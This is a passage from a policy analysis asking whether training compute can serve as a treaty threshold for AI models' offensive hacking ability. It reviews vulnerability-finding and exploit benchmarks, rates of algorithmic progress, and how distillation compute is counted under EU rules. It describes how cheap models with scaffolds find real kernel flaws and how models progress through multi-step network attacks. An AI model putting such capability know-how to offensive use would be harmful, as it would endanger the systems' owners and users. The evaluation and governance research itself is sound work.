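(The "at most" is there because Semgrep's tallies for DeepSeek R1 disagree with one another. Given the whole file, Opus 4.6 pointed to the right function seven times, but only after reporting something else.) None of these answers was complete, even when the models were given only the function. On the OpenBSD flaw, Gemini missed all eight times even with only the right function to read, and the cheaper Qwen model did about as well as Opus. Semgrep's results therefore weaken AISLE's claim about small models, but the models still don't rank neatly by size.

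AISLE had already gone beyond single functions. *System Over Model*, which Stanislav Fort published about a week after the Mythos announcement, describes a simple scaffold that scans whole files. (A scaffold is the software around a model that divides up its work and checks its results.) A cheap model first writes notes on what a file does, then searches the file for common kinds of memory error. Further rounds of questions filter out weak findings. On the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b found the flaw in all three runs and never reported it in the repaired version. Gpt-oss-20b found it in two runs out of three, and Qwen3 32B in one.

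Both companies tested GPT-5.4, which found the flaw in two of eight runs with Semgrep's plain request and in all three runs with AISLE's scaffold. The companies scored answers differently, and AISLE wrote its prompts knowing what kind of flaw was in the file, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. But the training compute was the same both times, and the scaffold seems to have mattered more than the choice among several of these models.

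AISLE also scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model OpenAI then sold. Hundreds of reported flaws passed the automatic checks. The company reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked with the help of coding assistants and reported several to FreeBSD's maintainers, who confirmed some of them. Its API costs for the whole project were less than $100. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had earlier found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and some of the 15 were missed by every model.

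In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent researcher clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, using two open-weight models on local hardware. Both models seemed to miss the flaw at first. A second run found it, but among so many false alarms that a person could easily have overlooked it. Small models can evidently help search for flaws if someone competent sorts the results.

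The dispute has continued over what Mythos misses. In an online discussion, Fort says that AISLE found six flaws in curl, a common tool for transferring data, after Mythos had examined it. This is a company's account of its own product, although Fort cites a post by curl's lead developer in support. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* reports that Mythos found only 20 of 144 confirmed cases of a web flaw that lets a user reach someone else's records. Semgrep had configured Mythos to look for many kinds of flaw at once and scored it by a different method from the other models, so the figure is weak evidence of how it compares with them. The result does suggest that Mythos, the strongest model of April 2026, left many flaws for others to find.

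### Where the strongest models pull ahead

AISLE and the government institutes measured different parts of an attack, and their results are fairly consistent when each part is considered separately. A small model can recognize a flaw in a short piece of code. Searching a large codebase takes a good scaffold, many cheap runs and a reviewer, and a small model may be enough for the runs. Most small models struggle to tell real flaws from false alarms, but gpt-oss-120b did this better than Kimi K2, which has six times as many active parameters.

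The results are different for turning a known flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench gives every model the location of the flaw, so the results don't depend on finding it. The leading models achieved code execution about half the time, but K3 never did. AISLE's small models could discuss in general terms how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw. When Fort described a practical obstacle that Mythos had overcome, none of them found the same solution. Several proposed others, but AISLE didn't test them, and Fort concedes that Mythos-class models may be distinctly better at this kind of engineering.

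Results on the range support the same conclusion. An attack on a network takes many steps in sequence, so a small difference in reliability at each step becomes a large difference in how often the whole attack succeeds. Suppose, for illustration, that one model completes any given step 98 percent of the time and another 90 percent, and that a failed step ends the attempt. The first would finish all 32 steps in about 52 percent of attempts and the second in about 3 percent. (Real models can retry a step, and the steps are not equally hard.) The two would look almost alike on a test of single steps. This may partly explain why V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 look better on AISI's narrow tasks than on its range.

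The later stages of hacking, building an attack and carrying it through a network, probably matter most for a treaty because they are closer to what negotiators would want to limit. Defenders also search for flaws, and an agreement that restricted every model able to recognize one would cover most models in use. The strongest models have a clear lead in the later stages, but it is unclear whether training compute explains that lead, because the companies that built them have not said how much they used.

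### The scores beside the compute figures

Training compute can be estimated with any confidence only for the open-weight models. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on K3's predecessor, gives 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, so the 6ND estimate of K2's training compute is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to Irregular. Its training compute would be 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it was trained on as many tokens as K2, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it was trained on as many as V4-Pro.

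| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Cyber result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 3 × 10²⁴ before post-training | Recognized the isolated FreeBSD flaw; false alarm on the repaired code in 3 runs of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | About 3 × 10²⁴ for the base model, DeepSeek-V3 | The same |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | About 5 × 10²⁴ (rough estimate) | Recognized the flaw; right about the repaired code in 3 runs of 3 |
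| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ before post-training | Level with Opus 4.5 on narrow tasks; below Sonnet 4.5 on the range |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Perhaps 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ before post-training | Step 17 of 32 on average; one full completion in ten |

Gpt-oss-120b takes little compute to run because it has only 5.1 billion active parameters, less than a sixth as many as Kimi K2, but its estimated training compute is higher than Kimi K2's. The estimate is uncertain because OpenAI has not published a token count. By the 6ND formula, the model would have needed some 160 trillion tokens to use that much compute, about five times as many as V4-Pro. Either a large share of the compute went to something other than ordinary pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, or the estimate is too high. AISLE's tests of gpt-oss-120b therefore show that a model with few active parameters can recognize flaws,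 but they don't establish that a model with little training compute can. Gpt-oss-20b is better evidence for that, since it presumably took much less compute to train.

The 2025 and 2026 models were given different tests, so the table as a whole cannot show a trend. Comparing V4-Pro with K3 does support compute as a measure, since K3 was probably trained with as much compute or more and got further on the range. But K3 is also three months newer, and a comparison of only two models is weak evidence.

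All five models were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty. V4-Pro is just below the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP before post-training, and K3 is close to or above it. None is near the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the Californian and New York laws. K3's pre-training would have needed about 160 trillion tokens to reach it. A treaty that required testing only above 10²⁶ FLOP would very likely have exempted a model that can sometimes complete a 32-step attack on a network without help.

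Post-training makes even the figures for open-weight models less certain. Reflection, an American company, trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens with 23.4 billion active parameters, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which works out to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company then ran reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If each chip had averaged 10¹⁴ operations per second, a small fraction of its maximum, this stage would have added 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or three quarters of the earlier figure. Reflection found that Beam kept improving across its tests as it spent more compute on this stage. This is evidence that more compute improves capability when a developer keeps the rest of the method the same, though Reflection was describing its tests as a whole and not cyber tests in particular.

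The closed models of 2026 have no public compute estimates, so nobody has been able to fit cyber scores to training compute across the frontier. The claim that more compute means more offensive capability is therefore untested where it matters most. For example, in CAISI's evaluation of V4-Pro, both V4-Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a cut-down version of GPT-5.4, scored 32 percent on the hacking puzzles. Only OpenAI knows how much compute the mini model took. If it took a tenth of V4-Pro's compute, the equal scores would count heavily against compute as a measure, but if it took the same amount, they would count in its favor.

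The closest available evidence uses parameter counts instead of training compute. *CyberCertBench* (2026) tested models on the kind of knowledge required for professional security certifications. Among open-weight models, it found a strong correlation between size and accuracy, but accuracy varied widely at any given size. Qwen3 14B and Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, scored close to Llama 3.1 405B, an older and much larger model. Parameter counts also leave out the amount of training data, and answering questions about security doesn't show that a model can break into a network.

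In one prominent case from 2025, the model trained with less compute was probably the more capable one. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about half a year earlier. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. From late 2024, new methods of reinforcement learning made post-training far more productive, and Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI applied the new methods to a smaller model because it was in a hurry and had not yet learned to use them at the scale of GPT-4.5.

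Epoch did not compare the two models' hacking ability, and its compute figures cover only the final training run, not experiments. It also expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute than GPT-4.5, so the reversal may have been temporary. Even so, a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only the weaker one, although the same company built both within a year. Epoch adds that the models trained with the most compute have often not been the best, and gives Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth as an example.

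### Forecasting from scores near zero

Even if every developer disclosed its training compute and researchers could fit cyber scores to it, negotiators would have to choose a threshold before anyone had trained the models it was meant to cover. They would therefore have to predict the scores of stronger models from those of weaker ones. The usual method is to train a series of small models in the same way, measure how performance rises with compute, and extrapolate. This works well for prediction error but often fails for scores on hard tasks. Small models score at or near zero on those tasks, so researchers can't tell from the scores how much compute a model needs before it starts to improve.

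van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, measured how badly such forecasts can go wrong. They used a series of language models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ FLOP, and tested them on grade-school arithmetic problems. Scores stayed near the floor until about 10²² FLOP. The largest model then solved 25.9 percent of the problems. A standard curve fitted to every model up to 10²² FLOP, only a factor of ten below the largest, gave a forecast 12 percentage points too low, so it missed almost half of the ability that was about to appear.

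The researchers address this by showing each model part of a worked solution and varying how much it sees. With enough help, even weak models solve some of the problems, and scores rise smoothly with both the amount of help and the amount of compute. The researchers fit one curve to all of these results and use it to predict how a large model would score with no help. In their best version, a curve fitted only to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOP predicted the largest model's score to within 3 points, although that model had used a thousand times as much compute. Across several families of models, the method cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

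These tests covered mathematics and general knowledge, and nobody has shown that the method works for hacking. The problem it addresses does occur in hacking. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and a few months later closed models began to solve them. Similarly, K3 achieved code execution on none of 41 flaws, but that score can't show whether the next Kimi model will succeed on one or twenty. ExploitBench's partial credit and AISI's count of completed steps help somewhat, because they distinguish a model that nearly succeeds from one that makes no progress.

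AISLE's test also, in effect, gave the models a large hint by showing them where to look. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, the larger models in a family generally stayed ahead of the smaller ones however much help they all received, whereas in AISLE's tests the models' ranking changed from task to task. One likely reason is that van Adrichem and colleagues compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained in the same way, while AISLE compared models from many developers with different data and methods. Heim and Koessler attach the same condition to their case for compute as a trigger, arguing that less compute gives a weaker model if the design and training method stay the same. An agreement between the United States and China would have to compare models with different designs and training methods.

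## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

Training methods also change from year to year, which bears on the second of the four tests for a yield-like measure, that it keeps its meaning over time. As methods improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capability. A simple formula describes the decline:

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

C₀ is the training compute of the first model to reach a given capability, C(t) is the compute needed to match it t years later, and r is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Compute would keep its meaning as a measure of capability only if r were 1. Suppose the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP. Two years later, a developer could match it with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP if r is 3, 10²³ if r is 10, or about 3 × 10²¹ if r is 60. Researchers have published estimates of r across that range.

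Researchers often express the fall in required compute in terms of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by rᵗ, where r is the factor by which efficiency improves each year and t is the number of years since a reference date. If r is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years after the reference date has an effective compute of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the developer would have needed to get the same result with the old methods. Both ways of stating the relation assume that r is the same for every capability and every size of training run, but it may vary with either.

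### Catching up and moving ahead

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which a MIRI researcher posted in December 2025, distinguishes two rates. Catch-up progress is how quickly compute requirements fall for a capability that some model has already reached. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and compute estimates. Progress at the frontier is how quickly better methods raise the best capability that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. This is much harder to measure because nobody has tested the old methods with today's compute. Researchers usually train a series of smaller models with the old methods and extrapolate from the results.

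Catching up is probably faster because a follower knows that the capability is possible and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The follower can also use a stronger model to produce training data, in which case some of the compute it appears to save was used by another developer.

When a ceiling is set below the compute of existing models, as in MIRI's draft treaty, the rate of catch-up progress matters most because it determines how soon somebody can reproduce an existing dangerous capability under the ceiling. Frontier progress matters more for a ceiling set above every existing model, since a developer could then reach a new capability for the first time without exceeding the ceiling.

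### Estimates from past models

Estimates usually start from an r of about 3, meaning that the compute needed falls about threefold each year. This figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by a team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. The team fitted a statistical model relating performance to compute and date, using data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a total reduction of about 22,000-fold over roughly a decade.

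Compute and methods improved together over those years, so their contributions are hard to separate. The 2024 study also assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill has shown that this assumption can greatly distort the result. The estimate of r is too low if the developers with the largest runs also had the best methods, because some of the methods' effect is then attributed to compute, and too high if developers with small runs had the best methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

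With a different team, Ho tried to get around the problem by comparing models that differ only in size. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent, and its score moves toward 0 or 100 along an S-shaped curve as the gap widens. With 1,324 scores, a computer can work out the capabilities and difficulties that fit best. The team then related capability to compute:

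capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. The team estimated k within three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each family with one recipe at several sizes, and the average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year's gain through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), so r is about 6.

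The range for that estimate is 1 to 50, mainly because k differs among the three families. Llama 2 has a k of 0.20, which gives an r of 4, and Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which gives an r of 20. A low k means that extra compute explains little of the improvement in models, so methods must explain more of it. The team doesn't know why Llama 3.1 is so different. It excluded models it knew to be distilled, but including them changed the result only to about 5.

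A paper by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker on forecasting time horizons gives another estimate, of about 3.5. A model's time horizon, as the research organization METR measures it, is the time a person would need for the longest tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure as covering the "entire stack", so it includes post-training. METR's tasks are mostly about software, which makes this estimate closer in subject to hacking than an average over all benchmarks.

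### Sixteen or sixty a year

The MIRI researcher measured catch-up directly and got much higher numbers. The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database and the capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each score from 5 to 60, in steps of five, the researcher picked out the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them. The slope of a line through those models is the rate at which the requirement fell between 2023 and 2025. The median of the slopes gives an r of 16. A mean using weights the researcher chose by judgment gives 57, rounded to 60 in the title.

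Each line is fitted to only two to eight models, and the slopes vary widely. At a score of 45, the estimate of r is about 30,000, based on six models released within seven months. At a score of 50, it is 2. No real process could make the compute needed for one score fall ten thousand times faster than the compute needed for a nearby score, so the median is more reliable than the mean.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind and a member of the *Rosetta Stone* team, raised several objections in the comments. He first suspected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers, in his view, had made up for inefficient methods with enormous amounts of compute, so any later model would look efficient by comparison. The researcher reran the analysis without them, and the mean fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the claim but pointed out that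 a mean that changes so much without one or two models isn't reliable.

His other objections are harder to answer. Newer models are more likely to have been trained with the benchmarks in mind, or to have seen the questions. Many also reason at length before they answer, so some of the compute has moved from training to use. The MIRI researcher also pointed out that the data leaves out closed models with no good compute estimate. OpenAI's o1, for example, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, in which case including it would have made the slope less steep. Shah accepted the point but expected that such gaps would usually make the estimate of r too low.

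Despite his objections, Shah agreed that 3 is too low for catch-up progress. He based his own forecast on DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Shah expected that a year later, the model reaching 65 with the least training compute would use about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies an r of roughly 13. He added that this measure overstates what he would call catch-up progress. After weighing this evidence with earlier studies, the MIRI researcher forecast an r of 20 for the coming year, with an 80 percent chance that it would fall between 2 and 200.

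Ho reviewed the published estimates in February 2026 and settled on an r of 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, for all of training including post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but notes that several different methods give a fall of several times a year. For example, gpt-oss-20b, the small OpenAI model that recognized the isolated FreeBSD flaw in AISLE's test, took about as much compute to train as OpenAI's GPT-3 did in 2020. It does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates an r of 2 to 5 from that comparison.

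| Estimate | r per year | Required compute halves every | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | About 3 | 8 months | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) | About 3.5 | 7 months | Pre-training and post-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | About 6 (1 to 50) | 5 months | Frontier models on 38 benchmarks |
| Epoch AI (2026) | About 10 (2 to 50) | 4 months | Ho's judgment, all training included |
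| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* (2025), median | 16 | 3 months | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 |
| The same post, weighted mean | About 60 | 2 months | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 |
| The same post, forecast | About 20 (2 to 200) | 3 months | Catch-up over the following year |

The estimates in the table differ partly because they cover different periods and measure different things. The lowest figure covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before developers learned to train models to reason. By one estimate, that change improved models as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would. If the whole gain came within the two and a half years that the MIRI post covers, it alone would contribute a factor of 2.5 a year to r, and it might not happen again. The high figures also measure how quickly later developers catch up on public benchmarks, where they have the most help.

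### Better data and better methods

Changes in model design alone seem unlikely to explain an r of 10. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019. At tenfold a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient over that period, yet Ho finds that the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Better training data is one likely explanation for such a large gain.

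Developers trained early language models on web pages scraped with little selection. They now filter that text heavily, pay experts to write examples, and use existing models to generate more. Beren Millidge (2025) notes in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell labeled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, most of it apparently from the big AI developers.

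*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) is more skeptical, crediting improvements to the core learning algorithm with less than a tenfold gain in efficiency between 2018 and early 2026, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, it uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, while training nanochat seven years later costs $73, about 600 times less. The post guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5, and better data for 8.

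Only improvements in methods and data reduce the number of operations. On that split, the compute needed for GPT-2's abilities fell 40-fold, which is an r of 1.7. The split is a rough guess by an author who says they have no experience training language models. For a similar case, Cunningham and colleagues give a faster rate, saying that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year.

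The same post questions a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a factor of about 4 a year. At that rate, the gain over seven years would be about 16,000-fold. The post suggests that Amodei may be counting some engineering twice, such as work to restore efficiency lost when a cluster grows. However, Amodei can see training records that outsiders can't.

Part of the fall in required compute comes from better data, which a treaty limit on compute would not restrict. A developer under such a limit could still buy better training examples, hire experts to write them or filter its text more carefully, and would have more reason to do so.

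### Gains that appear only in large runs

There is a serious argument that all of these rates are too high for a world with a compute ceiling. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain in the 2024 study. They varied one component at a time in a small Transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

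Together, all the changes tested, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so the improvements overlap. Adding other studies' estimates for mixture of experts, better datasets and better ways of cutting text into tokens brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a gap of nearly 300-fold.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the two designs improve at different speeds as compute grows. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the error that no model could remove, they fitted these curves:

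Transformer: remaining error ∝ C^(−0.093)

LSTM: remaining error ∝ C^(−0.067)

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of remaining error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level. The two exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in its compute. The team extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, its figure for training budgets in 2023, and estimated that replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer was equivalent to using 352 times as much compute.

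Correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and training data contributed another factor of 3.7, and it too mattered more in large runs. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The combined gain from 2012 to 2023 is about 3,360-fold, or an r of 2.1. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might have been only 20-fold, or an r of about 1.3.

Most of the progress therefore came from two changes whose benefits grew as developers scaled up. If developers adopt a design once and then only train larger models each year, efficiency will still rise steadily when each new model is compared with an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

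Under a ceiling, compute would stop growing, and r would lose the part that depends on that growth. The formula C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ would also no longer hold as written, because a developer who tried to reproduce a capability with less and less compute would lose some of the advantage of modern methods at each step down. The requirement would therefore fall more slowly over time. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at a factor of about 1.6 a year when the data and model size stay the same.

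The argument is weaker for the ceilings under discussion, because slow progress at 10¹⁶ FLOP is little evidence of how fast developers would progress with far more compute. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is about 77 times the 2023 budget in the extrapolation. Developers working just below it would already have nearly all the benefits of scale that the study describes, and would lose only those that need still larger runs.

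The estimates are also sensitive to the exponents. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to about 36,000, even with the curves passing through the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. This range corresponds to an r between 1.8 and 2.6. Ho, commenting on an earlier version of the paper, described it as "heroically extrapolating" across five orders of magnitude. The study also covers inventions only through 2023 and includes no experiments on datasets or reinforcement learning. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

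### How developers might respond to a ceiling

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favored large runs, and in an appendix they consider what would follow if compute stopped growing. The standard assumption is that capability depends on A × T, where A is the efficiency of the methods and T is training compute. For an extreme version of dependence on scale, they replace this with:

capability = min(A, T) × T

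In this version, better methods raise capability only until A equals T. If a treaty fixed T at 100 units, capability could never exceed 10,000, however good the methods became. A limit on compute would then eventually limit capability too, as its supporters want.

However, the same appendix suggests that developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs and had little reason to look for methods that work best at small scale. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might direct their research toward getting more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. In that case, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale is weak evidence of how much developers could achieve there if they tried.

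Cunningham and colleagues offer this as a possibility, without direct evidence. It is plausible, though, because methods for small runs can be found with small tests, whereas methods that help only at large scale take a lot of compute to discover. The mistake in dividing compute between parameters and data, for example, went uncorrected until 2022, partly because finding it took many large training runs. MIRI's draft would let anyone train models below 10²² FLOP without restriction, so it would not limit these small tests. MIRI therefore proposes restricting the research itself, which would be harder to check than a training run.

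AI systems might do some of that research. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. A ceiling would probably draw many skilled people into this work, so r under a ceiling could well be higher than the 1.6 that Gundlach measured without one.

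### General rates and hacking

None of these figures measures how fast the compute needed for offensive cyber capability falls. The 2024 study and the work of Gundlach and colleagues concern pre-training, and the other estimates come from general benchmarks or broad sets of software tasks. *A Rosetta Stone* includes Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, among its 38 benchmarks, but it combines the Cybench results with the others in an overall capability score.

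The compute needed for hacking could fall faster than the compute needed for general capability. A computer can check automatically whether an exploit worked, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning, and Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid progress mainly in tasks that are easy to verify. Developers can also favor one field over others. *Rosetta Stone* found that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, than their overall capability predicted. But the compute needed could fall more slowly for long attacks through a network, where the open-weight models in AISI's tests fell further behind than they did on short tasks.

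To measure r for hacking, researchers would need models from different dates that score equally on the same cyber test and whose training compute is known. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tied with Opus 4.5, which is five months older, on AISI's narrow tasks, but only V4-Pro's training compute is known, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP before post-training. The pair would imply an r of about 15 if Opus 4.5 took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but barely above 1 if it took 10²⁵ FLOP.

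## Distillation and compute spent on another model

Some developers catch up with less compute by distilling a model that somebody else trained. This is a problem for the third of the four tests, that the number belongs to the object measured. A bomb's yield doesn't depend on any other bomb, but the compute behind a distilled model can be 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP or more than twenty times that, depending on whether the count includes the model it learned from.

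### Two ways to learn from a teacher

One form of distillation works by matching probabilities. To predict the next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The developer runs the same text through the teacher and the student, compares their probabilities at each position, and adjusts the student's parameters to bring the two closer. The teacher's parameters stay fixed. A common measure of the mismatch at one position is:

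loss = −Σ pᵢ × ln(qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability the teacher gives token i, qᵢ is the probability the student gives it, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Ordinary pre-training uses the same formula, but with p equal to 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all the others. Suppose a security manual contains the phrase "overflows the buffer". In ordinary training, the student learns only that "buffer" came next. A teacher might assign a probability of 70 percent to "buffer", 20 percent to "stack" and almost nothing to "window", so the student also learns which other words would have made sense. In a post written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI notes that a strong teacher can therefore give a student more capability per operation than ordinary pre-training would. DistilBERT, an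 early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher.

The other form works through text. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, often collects several answers to each, and discards the poor ones. It then trains the student on the rest as if a person had written them. The filter can be very reliable in hacking because answers can be checked automatically. Filtering can also make the student better than the teacher's average, because if the teacher succeeds in one attempt out of ten, the student may be trained only on the successes.

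Anyone who can send prompts through an interface and save the answers can use the text method. Matching probabilities usually requires the teacher's weights, because commercial interfaces return few or none of the probabilities. A closed model's owner can therefore use both methods, while outsiders are mostly limited to text. Anyone can use both methods on a model with open weights.

### One student and three totals

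For an example, take a teacher with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. By the 6ND formula, its training took about 10²⁶ FLOP. The student has 50 billion active parameters and 16.7 trillion training tokens, for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One trillion of the student's tokens are text that the teacher wrote. The teacher needs only forward passes to write, at 2N operations per token, so (leaving out attention and the reading of prompts) the text costs:

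2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is a fifth of the student's training compute. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that generating training text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training the model, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

The cost also depends on the filter. If the developer keeps one answer in ten, the teacher has to write 10 trillion tokens to supply the same trillion, which takes 10²⁵ FLOP. The student's total could then be any of these:

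| What the total includes | Developer keeps all the text | Developer keeps one answer in ten |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| The student and the generated text | 6 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| The student, the text and the teacher's training | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | 1.15 × 10²⁶ |

The student's training compute alone is below every general threshold now in law, but adding the teacher's training compute puts the total above all of them. If only the compute used to generate the student's training text is added, whether the total crosses the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP depends on how strictly that text was filtered.

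Matching the teacher's probabilities takes about the same compute per token, because the teacher still has to process each token. Supplying probabilities for all 16.7 trillion of the student's tokens would take the teacher in the example 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train the student.

Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total produces some strange results. A company that distills ten small models from one teacher would count the same 10²⁶ FLOP ten times. A tiny chatbot that took 10²² FLOP to distill would be counted as using ten times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students wouldn't help much, because a finished model's total would fall whenever the company distilled another one. The teacher may also have been distilled from another model, whose compute might then have to be counted too.

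Even with complete records, nobody has a reliable way to convert the compute spent on a helper model into the improvement it brings to another model, according to a 2025 study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. (Heim co-wrote the study, which shares the main title *Training Compute Thresholds* with his 2024 paper.)

### Which of these costs the law counts

European law comes closest to counting both the compute used to train the student model and the compute used to generate its training text. A recital of the AI Act lists synthetic data generation, the use of models to write training data, among the activities that count toward training compute. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), if the text isn't public, the developer must count the forward passes that produced it, including those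 for discarded samples. In the guidelines' example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

In the same annex, the European Commission excludes the compute used to train a parent model for distillation. It does count the compute behind any existing weights that a developer merges into a new model or uses as its starting point. So a developer who copies a teacher's parameters takes on the teacher's compute, while one who copies its behavior does not. (A law firm's blog, Technology's Legal Edge (2025), reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for distilled versions too. It makes the point about the lower test of whether a model is general-purpose at all, and the annex's own wording is hard to square with it.)

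Compute used to generate text that is already public doesn't count either, since it may be impossible to distinguish that text from other public text. This is sensible for text that a developer finds on the web. But in the example with the strict filter, the developer might reduce its total from 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by publishing the teacher's output. The guidelines also allow an estimate to be wrong by up to 30 percent. If the developer doesn't filter the text, all the compute used to generate it falls within that margin.

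Excluding the training of teacher models matters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose pre-training used just under 10²⁵ FLOP. Under the guidelines, the compute DeepSeek used to train the specialist models it distilled into V4-Pro doesn't count, even though it trained them solely for V4-Pro. The final distillation counts, and presumably so do the specialists' forward passes.

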